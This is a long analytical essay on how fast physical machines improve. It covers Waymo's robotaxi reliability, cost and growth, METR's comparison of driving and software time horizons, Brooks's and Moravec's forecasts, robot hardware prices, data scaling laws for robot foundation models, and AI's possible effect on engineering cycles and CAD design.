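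An average rate is not enough to judge progress, because crash statistics leave out most problems like those that followed a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so stationary cars blocked intersections. Cars that run the same program can all get stuck at once, unlike human drivers, who make mistakes separately. Waymo therefore needs enough staff for its worst day. It has since changed the software, but Brooks also reports hours of traffic jams on 4 July 2026, and says the company pulled back from freeways that May after several safety incidents.

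The more reliable a car gets, the harder its remaining faults are to find. A million miles of driving gives engineers a thousand failures to study if the car fails once every thousand miles, but only one if it fails once every million. Improvements to a single component in McNerney's model also get harder to find, with each taking about twice as long as the last. To keep doubling reliability at a steady pace, a company needs to keep doubling its mileage or have good simulations, though simulation helps most with situations that engineers already know about.

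### The cost of a robotaxi

Figures from Waymo and Baidu imply that the costs of lidar and of complete robotaxis each fell by about 25% a year. A top lidar, the sensor robotaxis use to measure distances with laser light, cost about $75,000 when Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In 2017 Waymo said it had cut that cost by 90%. Baidu put the cost of a complete robotaxi at 480,000 yuan in 2021 and about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) three years later. These are the companies' own claims, with only two data points each, but the rate is three times the 8% a year at which the cost of American cars fell in Farmer and Lafond's data.

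Part of the saving comes from using fewer sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation equipment has 13 cameras and four lidars, down from 29 cameras and five lidars in the fifth. In May 2026 the company introduced it to passengers in the Ojai, a van it designed with the Chinese carmaker Geely. The Los Angeles Times describes the van as cheaper to deploy and better in extreme weather.

As with the $50,000 robot, cheaper electronics reduce only part of the total cost. If a $40,000 car carries $60,000 of sensors and computers, and only the sensors and computers get cheaper, by 25% a year, the total falls by 15% in the first year but only about 3% in the tenth. The company also has to pay for cleaning, charging and remote staff.

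### Growth from a small base

Waymo's weekly paid rides are the best record of how fast driverless cars have spread. The figures for 2023 and April 2025 come from eWeek, the 2024 figure from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and the February 2026 figure from Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

| Period | Paid rides a week | Growth at a yearly rate | Rides added per month |
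|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 5 times | about 3,000 |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 50,000 to 250,000 | 5.8 times | about 18,000 |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | 250,000 to 400,000 | 1.8 times | about 15,000 |
| February to October 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 1.4 times | about 12,500 |

In 2025 eWeek reported that Waymo's rides had grown about 25-fold in two years, and calculated that they would probably reach a million a week by early 2026 if this continued, but they reached 400,000. Since 2024 Waymo has added roughly the same number of rides each month, so growth has been closer to linear than exponential. The latest figures are uncertain, because Waymo says only "more than" 400,000 or 500,000. Herger asks in the title of a post whether the true number might be four million a month. That would be about 920,000 a week, or 33 rides a day for each of 4,000 cars,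 nearly twice what the official figure implies.

Mileage growth has also slowed, at least in the older cities. Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in early 2023, and by early 2026 its cars drove that far in less than two days. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put the total at 127 million in September 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported 220 million by the end of March 2026, an increase of about 15 million miles a month. Over the next three months, the cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the same five areas, so most of the growth in 2026 probably came from new cities.

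Fast growth from a small base shows that the service works and that people will pay for it, but it is weak evidence of how long the growth can last. Waymo's four million miles a week are about 0.006% of American driving. If Waymo doubled its mileage every year, it would need more than seven years to reach 1%.

Deployment depends on money as much as on technology. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, though other businesses contribute to both figures. Waymo's fleet grew from 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, doubling roughly every year. Dimauro reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would require growth of almost fourfold per year. Waymo could meet that target without improving how well its cars drive.

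### Driving compared with other AI tasks

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, has compared progress in driving with progress in software. It uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, though the system may finish much sooner. For example, an AI model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a programming job that takes an expert two hours.

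METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon for self-driving had a doubling time of about 20 months, slower than in any other field it examined. For software tasks, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) got the same result, 196 days, with a larger set of tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that software horizons may have been doubling about every four months since 2024.

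The driving figure is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver has to supervise. METR took the average distance between takeovers by the driver from a website that collects drivers' reports and data from their apps. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random, with an average of M hours between them, the chance of driving for t hours without one is e^(−t/M). The time horizon is the value of t at which this chance is one half, which is M ln 2, or about 0.69M. A car that needed help every 300 miles on average, with half of those miles in cities, would drive for an average of 7.5 hours between takeovers and have a time horizon of 5.2 hours.

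A doubling every 20 months is growth of about 52% a year, which is faster than Moore's law. This is evidence against the view that machines in the physical world can't improve as fast as chips, although time between errors is a different measure from performance per dollar. Progress in driving looks slow only compared with progress in AI software. Self-driving cars also need enormous improvement, because a taxi that fails on half its trips is useless. A thousandfold gain in reliability takes about 17 years at one doubling every 20 months, and less than six years at one every seven months.

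The comparison has serious weaknesses, and METR admits several of them. Tesla owners may use the system only where they expect it to work, which would make it look more reliable than it is. METR sees a bigger problem in the doubling time being based only on Tesla, since Waymo is probably far ahead but doesn't publish the necessary data.

The word "horizon" also means something different for a car. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. A long drive is mostly a series of short, separate problems, so Tesla's horizon measures how rarely the car makes a mistake, while the software horizon measures how hard a task the model can complete. The software tasks also have clearer instructions than real work and are scored automatically, whereas the driving data come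 from real roads. Some of the gap between seven months and 20 may therefore come from comparing test results with real-world use. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot measure horizons above 16 hours, so it no longer has a reliable software figure for the best models.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018, when many executives were promising self-driving cars within about three years, Brooks published a list of dated predictions. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. He has reviewed the list every January since.

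| Event | Not before | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed pick-up points in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities, in cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas in late 2026 |
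| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in a service area | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | 2027 (but by 2031) | Brooks knows of no city considering it, except perhaps Singapore |

Brooks's predictions were far more accurate than the executives', partly because of their form. A forecast that something will not happen before 2028 can fail only if it happens sooner, so a forecaster who picks late dates will rarely be wrong. Brooks also set deadlines for some predictions, such as the ban on human drivers, and he now thinks those deadlines were too optimistic.

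He explains his record by saying that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change proceed at very different speeds, and that people err by assuming one speed for all of them. Self-driving cars fit this explanation well. Stanford's car crossed the desert in 2005, the boldest promises came about a decade later, and passengers in most of Waymo's cities got their first rides in 2026. People who judged the technology by its demonstrations would have expected taxis far too soon, and the broken promises might have led others to give up on it shortly before it began to spread.

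Brooks himself has arguably become too pessimistic. By his own account, Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt, eight years early, like the one he had predicted for 2032. He doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. This is a reasonable reading of what he wrote in 2018, when "driverless" meant no human help at all. But passengers hardly care whether someone occasionally advises the car, and the company cares mainly about how many cars each worker can look after.

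He also underestimated Waymo's expansion in 2026. Waymo served five cities at the start of the year, and as late as the summer he expected it to reach ten by December. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 at the beginning of September. But Waymo's own plan was too optimistic. In February, when it served six areas, it said its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year. By November it had added nine in the United States.

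His prediction about 50 cities will probably prove correct, but for weaker reasons than he gives. He argues that Waymo would have to double in 2026 and then quintuple in 2027. It tripled instead, from five cities to 15, so another tripling would take it to 45 by the end of 2027. Hong reports that Waymo lists 15 more American cities as next, which would bring the total to 30. The result may also depend on how one counts cities, because Waymo reports metropolitan areas, and one area, such as Phoenix, can contain several of the country's 100 biggest cities.

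## How fast are robots improving, in body and in control?

Robots' computers have improved about as fast as chips, and robot prices have fallen by roughly 5% to 20% a year, depending on the robot. The robot hands that factories buy have hardly changed since the 1960s. Control has improved quickly since about 2023, as researchers began to train large neural networks on recordings of people and robots at work. But in the few independent tests, robots controlled by these networks still leave more than half of the work undone.

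### Moravec's timetable

To estimate how much computing power a robot needs, Hans Moravec, who spent decades on robot navigation, started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which makes about 10 million detections of edges and movement a second. A robot's vision program needed a few hundred instructions for each one, so he valued the retina at more than 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Scaling up by weight to the whole brain gave about 100 million MIPS, an extrapolation he admitted was risky. In 2003 he published this timetable:

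| Level of robot | Computing power | Expected date | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 10,000 MIPS | 2020 | almost any simple chore that someone had programmed |
| Mouse | 300,000 MIPS | about 2033 | learn slowly from success and failure |
| Monkey | 10 million MIPS | about 2043 | learn quickly by rehearsing actions in simulation |
| Human | 300 million MIPS | about 2053 | reason abstractly |

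In 1999 he had expected the same four stages in 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040, so over four years he had postponed the first date by ten years.

Computing power for robots has grown faster than Moravec expected. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a $3,500 computer for robots released in August 2025, performs up to about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. If each counted as an instruction, that would be 2 billion MIPS, nearly seven times what Moravec thought a human-level robot would need. The operations are much simpler than the instructions he had in mind, but even a tenth of that figure is far more than he thought a monkey-level robot would need.

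Moravec's forecast of robots that could do almost any simple chore had not come true by 2020. His more modest forecast, that within a decade robots with about 1,000 MIPS would find their own way through unfamiliar buildings, was more accurate. Vacuum cleaners that map a home and warehouse carts that need no floor markers became ordinary products in the 2010s. Most chores require hands as well as the sensors, computer and wheels needed for navigation.

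Software also limited progress, because more computing helped only where somebody had already written a program that could use it. The Foresight Institute describes a visit to Willow Garage, a Californian robotics laboratory, where one developer said they never debated whether to hire another person or buy a bigger computer. But when the laboratory moved one vision program to a graphics processor, it went from 13 seconds per image to 60 images per second, about 780 times as fast. The program could now keep up with a moving robot, though it recognised no more objects than before.

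### Motors and gears

An electric motor works best when it spins fast and pushes lightly, but a robot's elbow turns slowly and has to push hard, so engineers put gears between the two. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, friction aside, pushes 100 times as hard. This is the impedance matching that Whitney described for turbines and propellers.

Gears make a joint stiff because they multiply the motor's resistance to changing speed, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio. A ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies it by 10,000. An arm built this way hardly gives when it bumps into something, and the gear teeth take the shock. Makers of walking robots often choose larger motors and a ratio of about 10 to 1, which multiplies the resistance by only 100. But the larger motors weigh more and heat up when the robot holds a load still.

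Robot motors were about ten times as heavy and bulky as muscles that produce the same force, according to an engineer quoted in Robohub's *Why making robots is still hard* (2016). If motors keep improving at the measured 3% a year, closing that gap would take more than seventy years, although engineers can work around some of it with better joints and lighter frames.

Rodney Brooks doesn't expect mechanical improvements to lower prices much either. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him saying that today's robots may be four times as large as they need to be for human-sized loads, which might eventually allow a fourfold fall in price. This seems too pessimistic, because the price per kilogram can also fall. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, launched its 35-kilogram G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000, or about $460 a kilogram. An ordinary car costs about $20 a kilogram. A humanoid has far more motors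 for its weight and may never get close to a car's price per kilogram, but mass production could lower its price by much more than a factor of four.

### Batteries

In 2003 Honda's humanoid Asimo could walk or stand for half an hour on one charge, according to the encyclopaedia article *robotics* (Moravec, 2003). In 2016 Robohub reported that the most advanced humanoids ran for less than an hour. One of them, Boston Dynamics' Atlas, had needed a power cable a year earlier. The American company Figure claims its 2025 model runs for five hours on a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. From Asimo to Figure's model, running time rose tenfold in 22 years, or about 11% a year, though each company chooses its own test.

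Figure's numbers work out to an average power of 460 watts, so an eight-hour shift would take about 3.7 kilowatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh about 18 kilograms instead of 12, and the robot would use more energy to carry it. In a factory, a robot can recharge or swap batteries, so limited battery life is more a nuisance than a barrier. It matters more for a robot that has to work outdoors or lift heavy loads.

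Battery prices have fallen much faster than energy per kilogram has risen. In BloombergNEF's yearly survey, the average inflation-adjusted price of a lithium-ion pack fell 16% a year, from $806 per kilowatt-hour in 2013 to $115 in 2024. At the 2024 price, Figure's battery would cost less than $300, although small manufacturers pay more than carmakers do. Energy per kilogram has grown by only about 7% a year in the long historical series, which limits how long a robot can work without stopping.

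### Hands and touch

The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that move together and apart. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks compares grippers he used in the 1970s with ones his company sold forty years later, and finds that the only difference is a camera. Factories also use suction cups, and retailers have adopted soft packaging that suits them. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

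Human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors in their hairless skin, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, and others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When the researchers anaesthetise her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and needs about four times as long.

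The number of sensing points is no longer the main obstacle to robot touch. Meta's Digit 360, an artificial fingertip for researchers announced in 2024, uses a camera behind a soft surface and has more than 8 million sensing points by Meta's count. But a robot also needs sensors across its palm and fingers that can survive months of rubbing, and software that can use their signals.

### Prices and buyers

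Industrial robots have become cheaper at a steady but moderate pace. In *Robots at Work* (2018), the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels report that robot prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or 4.5% a year. After adjusting for improvements in quality, prices fell by about four-fifths, or 10% a year.

For humanoids, the change looks much larger. Asimo cost about a million dollars per unit, according to Moravec, and Honda built only a dozen or so of the version he described. The G1 is roughly the same height and costs a sixtieth as much, a fall of about 18% a year over 21 years. This comparison overstates the trend, because Asimo was a hand-built showpiece and the basic G1 comes without working fingers. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen by 40% in a year, about twice as fast as it had expected, and credited cheaper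 parts and more suppliers.

The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, barely more than the 526,000 installed in 2021. About 4.7 million were in use in 2024, mostly for moving, welding and assembly. At that year's rate of installation, the number of robots ever made would take almost nine years to double. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, costs would fall by less than 3% a year.

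Humanoids are at a much earlier point on their experience curve. Estimates of 2025 shipments range from about 13,000 (from the research firm Omdia) to 18,000 (from IDC, another research firm), and most of the robots came from China. IDC's figure was about six times the previous year's. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 and hoped to reach 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026. If cumulative production tripled every year, costs would fall by 30% a year at the same 80% ratio, but growth that fast can't last once the numbers are large.

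It also depends on buyers finding uses for the robots. Most humanoids so far have gone to universities, software developers, entertainers and centres that record training data. A few do repetitive factory or warehouse work. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved 100,000 boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, where they had started in mid-2024. That is about 200 a day, which one person could move in an hour or two.

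### Why a robot's price falls more slowly over time

As with the robotaxi, the total cost falls more slowly each year, even if every part gets cheaper at a steady rate. Take an invented robot that costs 100, of which computing is 25, batteries are 15 and mechanics are 60. Suppose their costs fall by 35%, 12% and 8% a year:

| Year | Computing | Batteries | Mechanics | Total | Fall in the following year |
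|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 15 | 60 | 100 | 15% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 39.5 | 50 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 26.1 | 31 | 9% |

After ten years the robot costs about 31. The yearly drop in its cost has slowed from 15% to 9%, close to the rate for the mechanical parts, which now make up 85% of the cost. A forecaster who assumed the first year's 15% drop would continue for the decade would have predicted a cost of about 19.

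Faster progress in chips would barely lower this robot's cost. If the cost of computing fell by 50% a year instead of 35%, the final cost would be only 0.3 lower. If the cost of the mechanics fell by 12% a year instead of 8%, the final cost would be 21 instead of 31. The calculation assumes that the design stays the same. In practice, the makers may spend the savings on a more powerful computer, so that the robot does more but its price falls even more slowly.

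### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on data from many robots and tasks, that turns images and instructions into movements. Programmers used to write separate software to recognise a cup, plan a path to it and close the gripper. A foundation model replaces most of this software with one trained system. Most of these models have two parts, a structure that the Substack essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* also outlines.

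 In outline, they work like this:

1. The robot's cameras supply images, and a person supplies an instruction such as "fold the towel".
2. A vision-language model, which its developers have already trained on pictures and text from the web, turns these into a list of numbers that represents the scene and the goal.
3. A second network starts from random movements and corrects them in several steps until they form a short, smooth sequence. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, produces 50 movements in ten steps.
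4. The robot carries out some of the sequence, looks again and repeats the process.

The second network learns by imitation. Engineers record a person guiding a robot through a task, add random noise to the recorded movements and train the network to remove the noise. They usually train it first on a broad mixture of tasks and robots, then on a smaller set of recordings of the specific job.

This approach may also make a robot's program less dependent on its body. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one walking program on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. If that works for hands and arms too, a manufacturer could change a joint without starting the software over, which would reduce coupling in McNerney's sense.

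### Scaling laws for robot data

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or to the amount of data or computing used to train it. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) is the most careful test of one on real robots. Researchers used a handheld gripper with a camera to record people doing two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat. They collected 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, and trained models on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places. A robot then tried each task in eight new places with objects it had never handled. Testers scored every step and did not choose which model ran next.

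The gap between the robot's score and a perfect one followed a power law:

gap = β × N^α

Here N is the number of settings, β is a constant and α is a negative exponent. For the mouse task, the robot scored about 0.93 with 32 settings, and the researchers predict that 0.99 would take 1,191. These figures imply an exponent of about −0.5, so four times as many settings would halve the remaining error, and cutting it tenfold would take about eighty times as many. The fit uses six data points per task, and nobody had tested the prediction when the paper came out.

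Varying the objects and places helped far more than recording more demonstrations with the same ones. Beyond about 50 demonstrations per setting, extra ones added almost nothing. The researchers then used this approach to train models to fold towels and unplug chargers. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a success rate of about 90% in new places. Each model could do only one task, though, and a general household robot would have to do thousands.

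Later studies used much more data and found different curves:

- *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success kept rising as robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off.
- *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) added 100 to 50,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. Success in a simulated test rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours, with the largest gains in unfamiliar conditions.
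- *UniWAM* (2026) found that human video made robots worse when training data were scarce and helped only from about 1,000 hours.
- *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) found that more data reduced errors more than a larger network did.
- *RoboJEPA* (2026), on models that predict what a robot's actions will lead to, fits a power law whose exponent changes as computing grows. It forecast the errors of larger models two to three times as accurately as an ordinary power law.

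The shape of the curve determines whether robots can improve exponentially. Suppose the amount of varied data doubles every year. Under a power law with an exponent of −0.5, errors fall by about 30% a year, which is exponential improvement. Under the logarithmic law, the success rate rises by the same number of percentage points each year, which is linear. The two curves can look similar over a short range, so we can't yet tell from the published data which one robots will follow.

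Many studies also measure how well a network predicts recorded movements, because robot trials are slow and expensive. *UniWAM* found that prediction error fell together with failures on a real robot, but the 2024 study found that it often did not predict real performance. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a power law for prediction error after training on 270,000 hours of data, but lower error may not mean better performance on real robots. The text does not give the exponent, which determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, and about a thousand times as much with 0.1.

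### Success rates, speed and unfamiliar settings

The highest published success rates also come from Generalist AI. Its *GEN-1*, from April 2026, presents robots that repeat dexterous tasks for hours. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the company reports 99% success on tasks where earlier models succeeded 64% of the time, at about three times the speed, after one hour of robot data for each task. According to longform.social, the robots folded T-shirts 86 times in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. They folded a box in about 12 seconds, down from 34.

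These are real gains, but 99% is not yet very reliable for a fast machine. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds and fails once in a hundred tries will fail every 20 minutes on average, or 24 times in an eight-hour shift. The short runs are also weak evidence, because even if all 86 shirts came out right, the true success rate could be as low as about 97%.

Robots score much lower when outsiders choose the tasks. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0 in their own laboratory, without training it further, and on average it got 42% of the way through a task. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* describes a contest in which one program must do 50 household tasks in a detailed simulation. The 2025 winner scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks.

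The results differ mainly because of preparation. Generalist AI trained its model on the exact task, while the Pennsylvania researchers asked theirs to handle whatever they put in front of it. Preparation also helped the company's newer model. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model can learn a new task from one example, but notes that the tasks are simple and short. In the company's tests, it succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. That preparation is practical for a factory job repeated all year, but not for every new object in a household.

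Broad training still helps. In blind tests in 2025, the Toyota Research Institute found that broadly trained models needed only a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task. Common standards for testing robots are only starting to appear. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026) describes a contest with 526 teams, but AGIBOT, which ran it, makes robots itself. The Robot Report also says that the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the American standards agency NIST both proposed tests for humanoids in 2026.

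### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla are training humanoids on the wrong data, because video of people's hands leaves out what the hands feel. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, partly because engineers already knew how to record each of them and prepare the data in a form that preserved what people need. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades learning which parts of a sound signal make speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, and he has separately predicted that Brooks

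's own measure, deployable dexterity, will remain "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036.

In the comments under the essay, one reader objected that critics had said much the same about language models, which learned to write well from text alone, without sight or touch. Another cited Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that factory work demands a very different level of dexterity, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag, feel for the right object and pull it out. He added that he objects only to relying on ordinary cameras, not to other kinds of sensor.

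In the film, the woman lit the match with numb fingertips, so touch was not strictly necessary, but she took four times as long, still had feeling in the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with all her senses. Generalist AI collects its data with wearable pincers that record small movements and images, according to the Ars Technica report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Its robots can fold boxes and service vacuum cleaners, so a useful range of work doesn't need anything like human touch. Brooks's argument is stronger for tasks where the hand hides the object or a slightly wrong grip breaks it.

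### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks the main shortage is of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. (At 250 words a minute without a break, that is about 13 trillion words.) The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to build a general-purpose robot.

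He considers two shortcuts inadequate. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that engineers can't model accurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. He proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning is unreliable, and collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages.

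Generalist AI declared within three months that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Its 270,000 hours of data amount to about 31 years, and by April 2026 it claimed more than half a million hours, or 57 years. It reported adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data every year. At that pace, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, but if the pace doubled every year, it would take about ten. The company's figures suggest that the pace changed little between November and April.

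Robots may not need so much data, however. They start from models that have learned about objects and language from the web, and the study of water pouring and mouse placing found that the variety of the data matters more than the number of hours. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* argues that cheap arms and handheld grippers have made varied data much easier to collect, and that data will solve robotics "eventually". It also predicts that recordings of people will run out at some point, and that robots will then have to learn from their own attempts.

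Other roboticists are divided. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports on a debate at a large conference in May 2025. Russ Tedrake described robots that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes, and that began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to. Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems without mathematical models may work and then suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where safety is at stake. Both sides expected to need some data and some models, and Tedrake said that solving robotics might take decades. The gap is real, but the 100,000-year figure is better understood as the size of a dataset than as a forecast of how long closing the gap will take.

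### Does better control make up for a poor body?

Better control makes up for imprecise bodies but not for weak, fragile or clumsy ones. A traditional robot arm has to return to the same position every time because it follows recorded coordinates without visual feedback. This takes stiff joints and accurate gears, and a standard research arm cost about $30,000. For little more than that, a laboratory can now buy a mobile kit with four arms, according to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*. The cheaper arms are much less repeatable, but they can do more tasks because a trained program uses camera images to correct the gripper's errors. In this case, progress in computing reduces the cost of the mechanics.

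*ScaleVLA* (2026) finds that a network of 552 billion parameters plugs in a charger more reliably than one of 2 billion. The larger network also needs more computing hardware, which a mobile robot has to carry and power or reach over a wireless link.

Once a program can do a job, the weaknesses of the body become easier to see. Figure ran a humanoid at a BMW factory in South Carolina for about eleven months, and it loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. Figure said the forearm was the part most likely to fail, because engineers had packed motors, wiring and electronics into a small, hot space. Whitney described this trade-off, in which limited space forces parts together. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence tried a set of household challenges that a colleague of Brooks had proposed. Its robots managed several, but the company did not attempt to turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out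 because the gripper was too wide to fit inside.

Walking near people is the hardest case. Better software can make falls rarer, but it doesn't make the robot lighter. Brooks calculates that a humanoid twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy to balance. It also falls from twice the height, so it lands with about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid. A commenter under his essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, says that companies can keep robots behind barriers for now and that a robot safe enough to work outside them is about two years away. Until then, a humanoid has to work in a separate area, where a wheeled machine could often do the same job for less.

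## Can AI speed up the engineering and production of machines?

AI can already do some computer-based engineering work many times faster than people, but much of the work of developing a machine is making and testing physical objects. The historical improvement rates all come from human engineering. AI could raise them, by an amount that depends mainly on how much of the work it speeds up.

### The development cycle

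Engineers who develop a machine design it, simulate it, build prototypes and test them. They then get the machine certified, which means convincing a regulator that it is safe, and prepare the tooling, such as the moulds and jigs a factory needs to produce it. If AI makes a share s of this cycle m times as fast, the whole cycle becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

times as fast. With s = 0.5 and m = 10, the gain is about 1.8 times. If AI did its half of the work instantly, the gain would still be only 2 times.

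The shares differ a good deal between machines. For an invented robot that takes 40 months to develop, the calculation might look like this:

| Stage | Months now | Design and simulation 10 times as fast | Other stages also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Simulation | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prototypes | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Testing | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Certification | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Tooling | 6 | 6 | 3 |
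| Total | 40 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Gain | | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

Once design is fast, doubling the speed of the workshop and the test track helps far more than any further gain in design.

The formula assumes that engineers still go through every stage, one after another. Good simulations might let them skip some of the work, as DARPA hoped with META. If the robot's makers can drop one of their usual three rounds of building and testing prototypes, the time falls from 25.6 months to about 21.

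A faster cycle may not raise the improvement rate much. If each new generation of electric motors improves by the same percentage as the last, generations that arrive 1.8 times as often would raise the measured rate of 3.1% a year to 5.6%. Matching the 36.3% rate for chips would require a cycle almost 12 times as fast, so even an AI that worked instantly would have to take over tasks that make up at least 91% of the current cycle time.

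McNerney's model is even less encouraging, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose the number of attempts engineers make each year jumps to 1.8 times its current level, then grows at its old rate. If γd* = 3, costs end up about 18% lower than they would have been, but after that they fall no faster than before. A thousandfold jump would cut costs to a tenth of what they would have been. AI could plausibly try that many designs on a computer, but costs would fall that much only if a simulated attempt were about as informative as a real one.

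### AI in mechanical design

Mechanical engineers draw parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software, which can store a part as a series of editable steps, such as extending a rectangle into a block and cutting a hole in it. An experienced engineer can take weeks to model an aerospace part in detail. Language models can write the steps as a program, and researchers usually test this ability by asking a language model to reproduce a known part.

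*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI systems on copying 18,000 shapes. The main score is the volume shared by the copy and the original, divided by the total volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Given a single picture, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.41. A specialised program scored 0.86, but it was given the complete three-dimensional surface of the part.

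A part with a serious fault can still score high. A gear without teeth, for example, fills nearly the same space as a working one. Opus scored 0.11 on a stricter measure, which counts only surface points that lie close to where they should be. Among parts made with simple operations, scores generally fell as the number of faces rose.

Unlike engineers, the models in that test could not use tools or correct their work. In *CADMAGEDDON* (2026), an AI agent with specialized tools for inspecting shapes scored 0.933 on 23 parts, at about a dollar each. The same language model scored 0.790 with general-purpose tools and returned nothing for two parts. Leading models without the specialized tools had scored at most 0.59 on these parts, but they had only four pictures to work from, while the agent had the full shape.

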